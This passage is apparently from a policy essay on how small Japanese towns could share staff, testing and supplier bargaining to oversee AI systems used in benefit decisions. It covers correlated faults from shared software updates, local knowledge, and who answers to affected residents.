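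The towns could learn this without moving any staff if they recorded their checks in the same way and sent them to one place. Their combined sample would be even larger than the team's. They would need no new organisation, and each town would stay in charge of its own work. The towns would have to agree on what counts as an error, and someone would have to spend a few hours adding up the results.

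The pooled team also corrects fewer cases, 40 compared with 96. But it has 2,600 hours left, which two specialists could use to test each update before the towns receive it, read the logs and trace errors to their causes. The 40 towns have 800 errors a year in total. If the team found the cause of a tenth of them and the supplier fixed it, 80 residents a year would avoid an error, more than making up for the 56 fewer corrections.

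The team's success depends on finding the two specialists. Two generalists on a three-year rotation might spend much of their time learning the job, and the towns would then have given up their own checks and gained very little.

### When one fault reaches every town

Suppose the supplier updates the system, and the new version misapplies a rule about people who moved during the year. It wrongly recommends refusing five claims in each town, and the towns follow the recommendations. Across all the towns sharing the system, 200 residents lose their benefit, whereas only five would if the system served a single town.

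A random check of one case in ten would include about 20 of those 200 claims, so the pooled team has a good chance of noticing the fault. But if the team also misunderstands the rule, it will approve all 20 and could then repeat the mistake in its guidance for the 40 towns.

Having a separate reviewer in each town makes it more likely that someone will spot the fault. If each of 40 reviewers had only a 10 per cent chance of spotting it and judged independently, the chance that at least one would spot it would be 98.5 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). The real chance would be lower, because reviewers who have taken the same course tend to miss the same things. A reviewer who spots the fault can also protect only their own town unless there is somewhere to report it.

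Each town could therefore keep 20 of its 100 hours and give the rest to the team, which would still have 3,200 hours. In those 20 hours, a town could check about 80 local cases a year, provided the team did the background reading. The team would need a simple way to receive reports and a duty to warn all the other towns when a report looks serious.

A shared system can be safer on average but make the worst years worse. Suppose 40 towns each run a separate system with a 20 per cent chance of a serious unnoticed fault in a given year. On average, eight towns will be affected each year. If the towns share one system, and good testing cuts the chance to 10 per cent, the average falls to four. But all 40 towns will be affected in one year out of ten, on average, and none in the other nine. Neighbouring towns can't help each other in a year with a fault, because they all have the same backlog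 of wrong decisions.

How towns receive updates affects this risk. According to the ministry's comparison of AI services, the supplier of an ordinary cloud service may switch to a newer model at any time, while a closed network receives it only after some preparation. That delay gives a team time to test the update. The towns could also introduce each update in two or three places first, then in the rest a month later if nothing went wrong.

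Towns that avoid formal cooperation still face the danger. The four generative AI services that Japanese local governments use most are all made for local governments, and most users have not customised theirs. So many towns already depend on the same software, without a common team to monitor it.

### Bargaining power and its limits

Larger buyers can ask more of suppliers. A small town that accepts a supplier's standard terms is in no position to demand logs, notice of updates or a test on its own cases, but a prefecture that represents 15 or 40 municipalities might be. In the October 2025 survey, local governments reported 741 cases in which they used or planned to use generative AI under a supplier's standard terms, and 616 under other arrangements, such as individually negotiated contracts.

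In its announcement, Saitama stresses the lower price. The same negotiation could also cover access to logs and a right to delay updates, at little extra cost to the towns, but it would have to take place before they sign.

The members also have to tell each other about problems. The ministry lists exchanging manuals and solutions as one benefit of joint purchasing, and one member of its working group asked for failed uses of AI to be published as well as successes. Officials may be reluctant to publicise a failure, but a pooled team could collect the reports and pass them on without naming the town.

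### Local knowledge and responsibility

A central team will know the software better than a town's staff do, but it will know less about the town. It may not know that a bus route has closed, or that one town gives its own allowance for snow clearing. Aichi Prefecture and 39 of its municipalities found a practical solution for their shared chatbot. The prefecture wrote a basic set of questions and answers, and each municipality then adapted the answers to its own services.

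The same method would suit testing. The team could keep a common set of test cases, and each town could add 10 or 20 of its own, including some that depend on local rules. This would take town staff about a day a year and give them some practice in deciding cases by themselves.

Responsibility is harder to divide when systems are shared. 堀内, a researcher at an institute for local government studies, points out that a leak or breakdown involving a shared system is no longer a matter between one municipality and one supplier. An affected resident then can't fully trace who is responsible. The town may refer her to the prefecture, which refers her to the supplier, whose contract is with someone else.

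This is a serious objection, but the towns can deal with much of it in their agreement. The town that made the decision should receive every complaint, so that residents never need to know who runs the software. It should also correct any mistake and pay what it owes, then recover the cost from the team or the supplier.

The second part of 堀内's criticism is harder to answer. 堀内 argues that few people will be able to control advanced AI and everyone else will depend on them, so fewer people will be able to monitor public services. A pooled team gives a town access to such specialists, but it also concentrates the knowledge in one office. If the team says that a system is safe, there may be no one in the 40 towns who can challenge that judgment. An outside audit every year or two would help, as would publishing the team's error figures in a form that local assemblies can understand.

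堀内 also argues that municipalities should assign staff to exercising public authority, such as deciding on permits and grants, and not only to planning. The division of work in the example fits this, because a town official would still review refusals while the team monitors the whole system.

### Prefectures, the state and the town's right to say no

The Digital Agency could in principle supervise AI for every municipality. It has more specialists than any prefecture. A participant from local government told the July 2025 hearing that small towns could make little progress alone and would welcome the agency's tools. But the agency said it expected municipalities to develop or buy most of their own applications. It might supply prototypes in fields such as disaster prevention, where companies see little profit, but it warned that its budget was tight. A national platform may also lag behind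 the market. At the time, many of the latest AI services processed data abroad, so the agency could not offer them on the government cloud.

The Local Government System Research Council returned to these questions in 2026 and has begun to consider AI as well as the possible transfer of municipal tasks to prefectures or the state. A paper for its May meeting noted that local governments now have to work out how to use and manage AI agents. In June its expert committee looked at standardisation, which gives municipalities common data formats and makes it easier for them to outsource work jointly. The Tokyo Foundation's *Future Local Government Architecture*, a research project on local government in a shrinking population, goes further and asks whether Japan should keep two levels of local government.

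If the council recommends shared AI, it will face the mayors' old objection. Its predecessor was aware of the problem, and one of that council's papers has a section on how different methods of digitalisation affect local governments' freedom. Voluntary schemes such as Saitama's avoid most of the difficulty, but they seem to attract cities before the small towns that need help most. Compulsory membership would include those towns but take away their choice.

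As a compromise, the national government could pay for the common team and let each town decide whether to use it. The agreement should also let a town stop using the AI for its own cases without asking the other 39. That right is of little use unless staff can still do the work by hand for a few weeks, so the town would need a written procedure and at least two people who have practised it.
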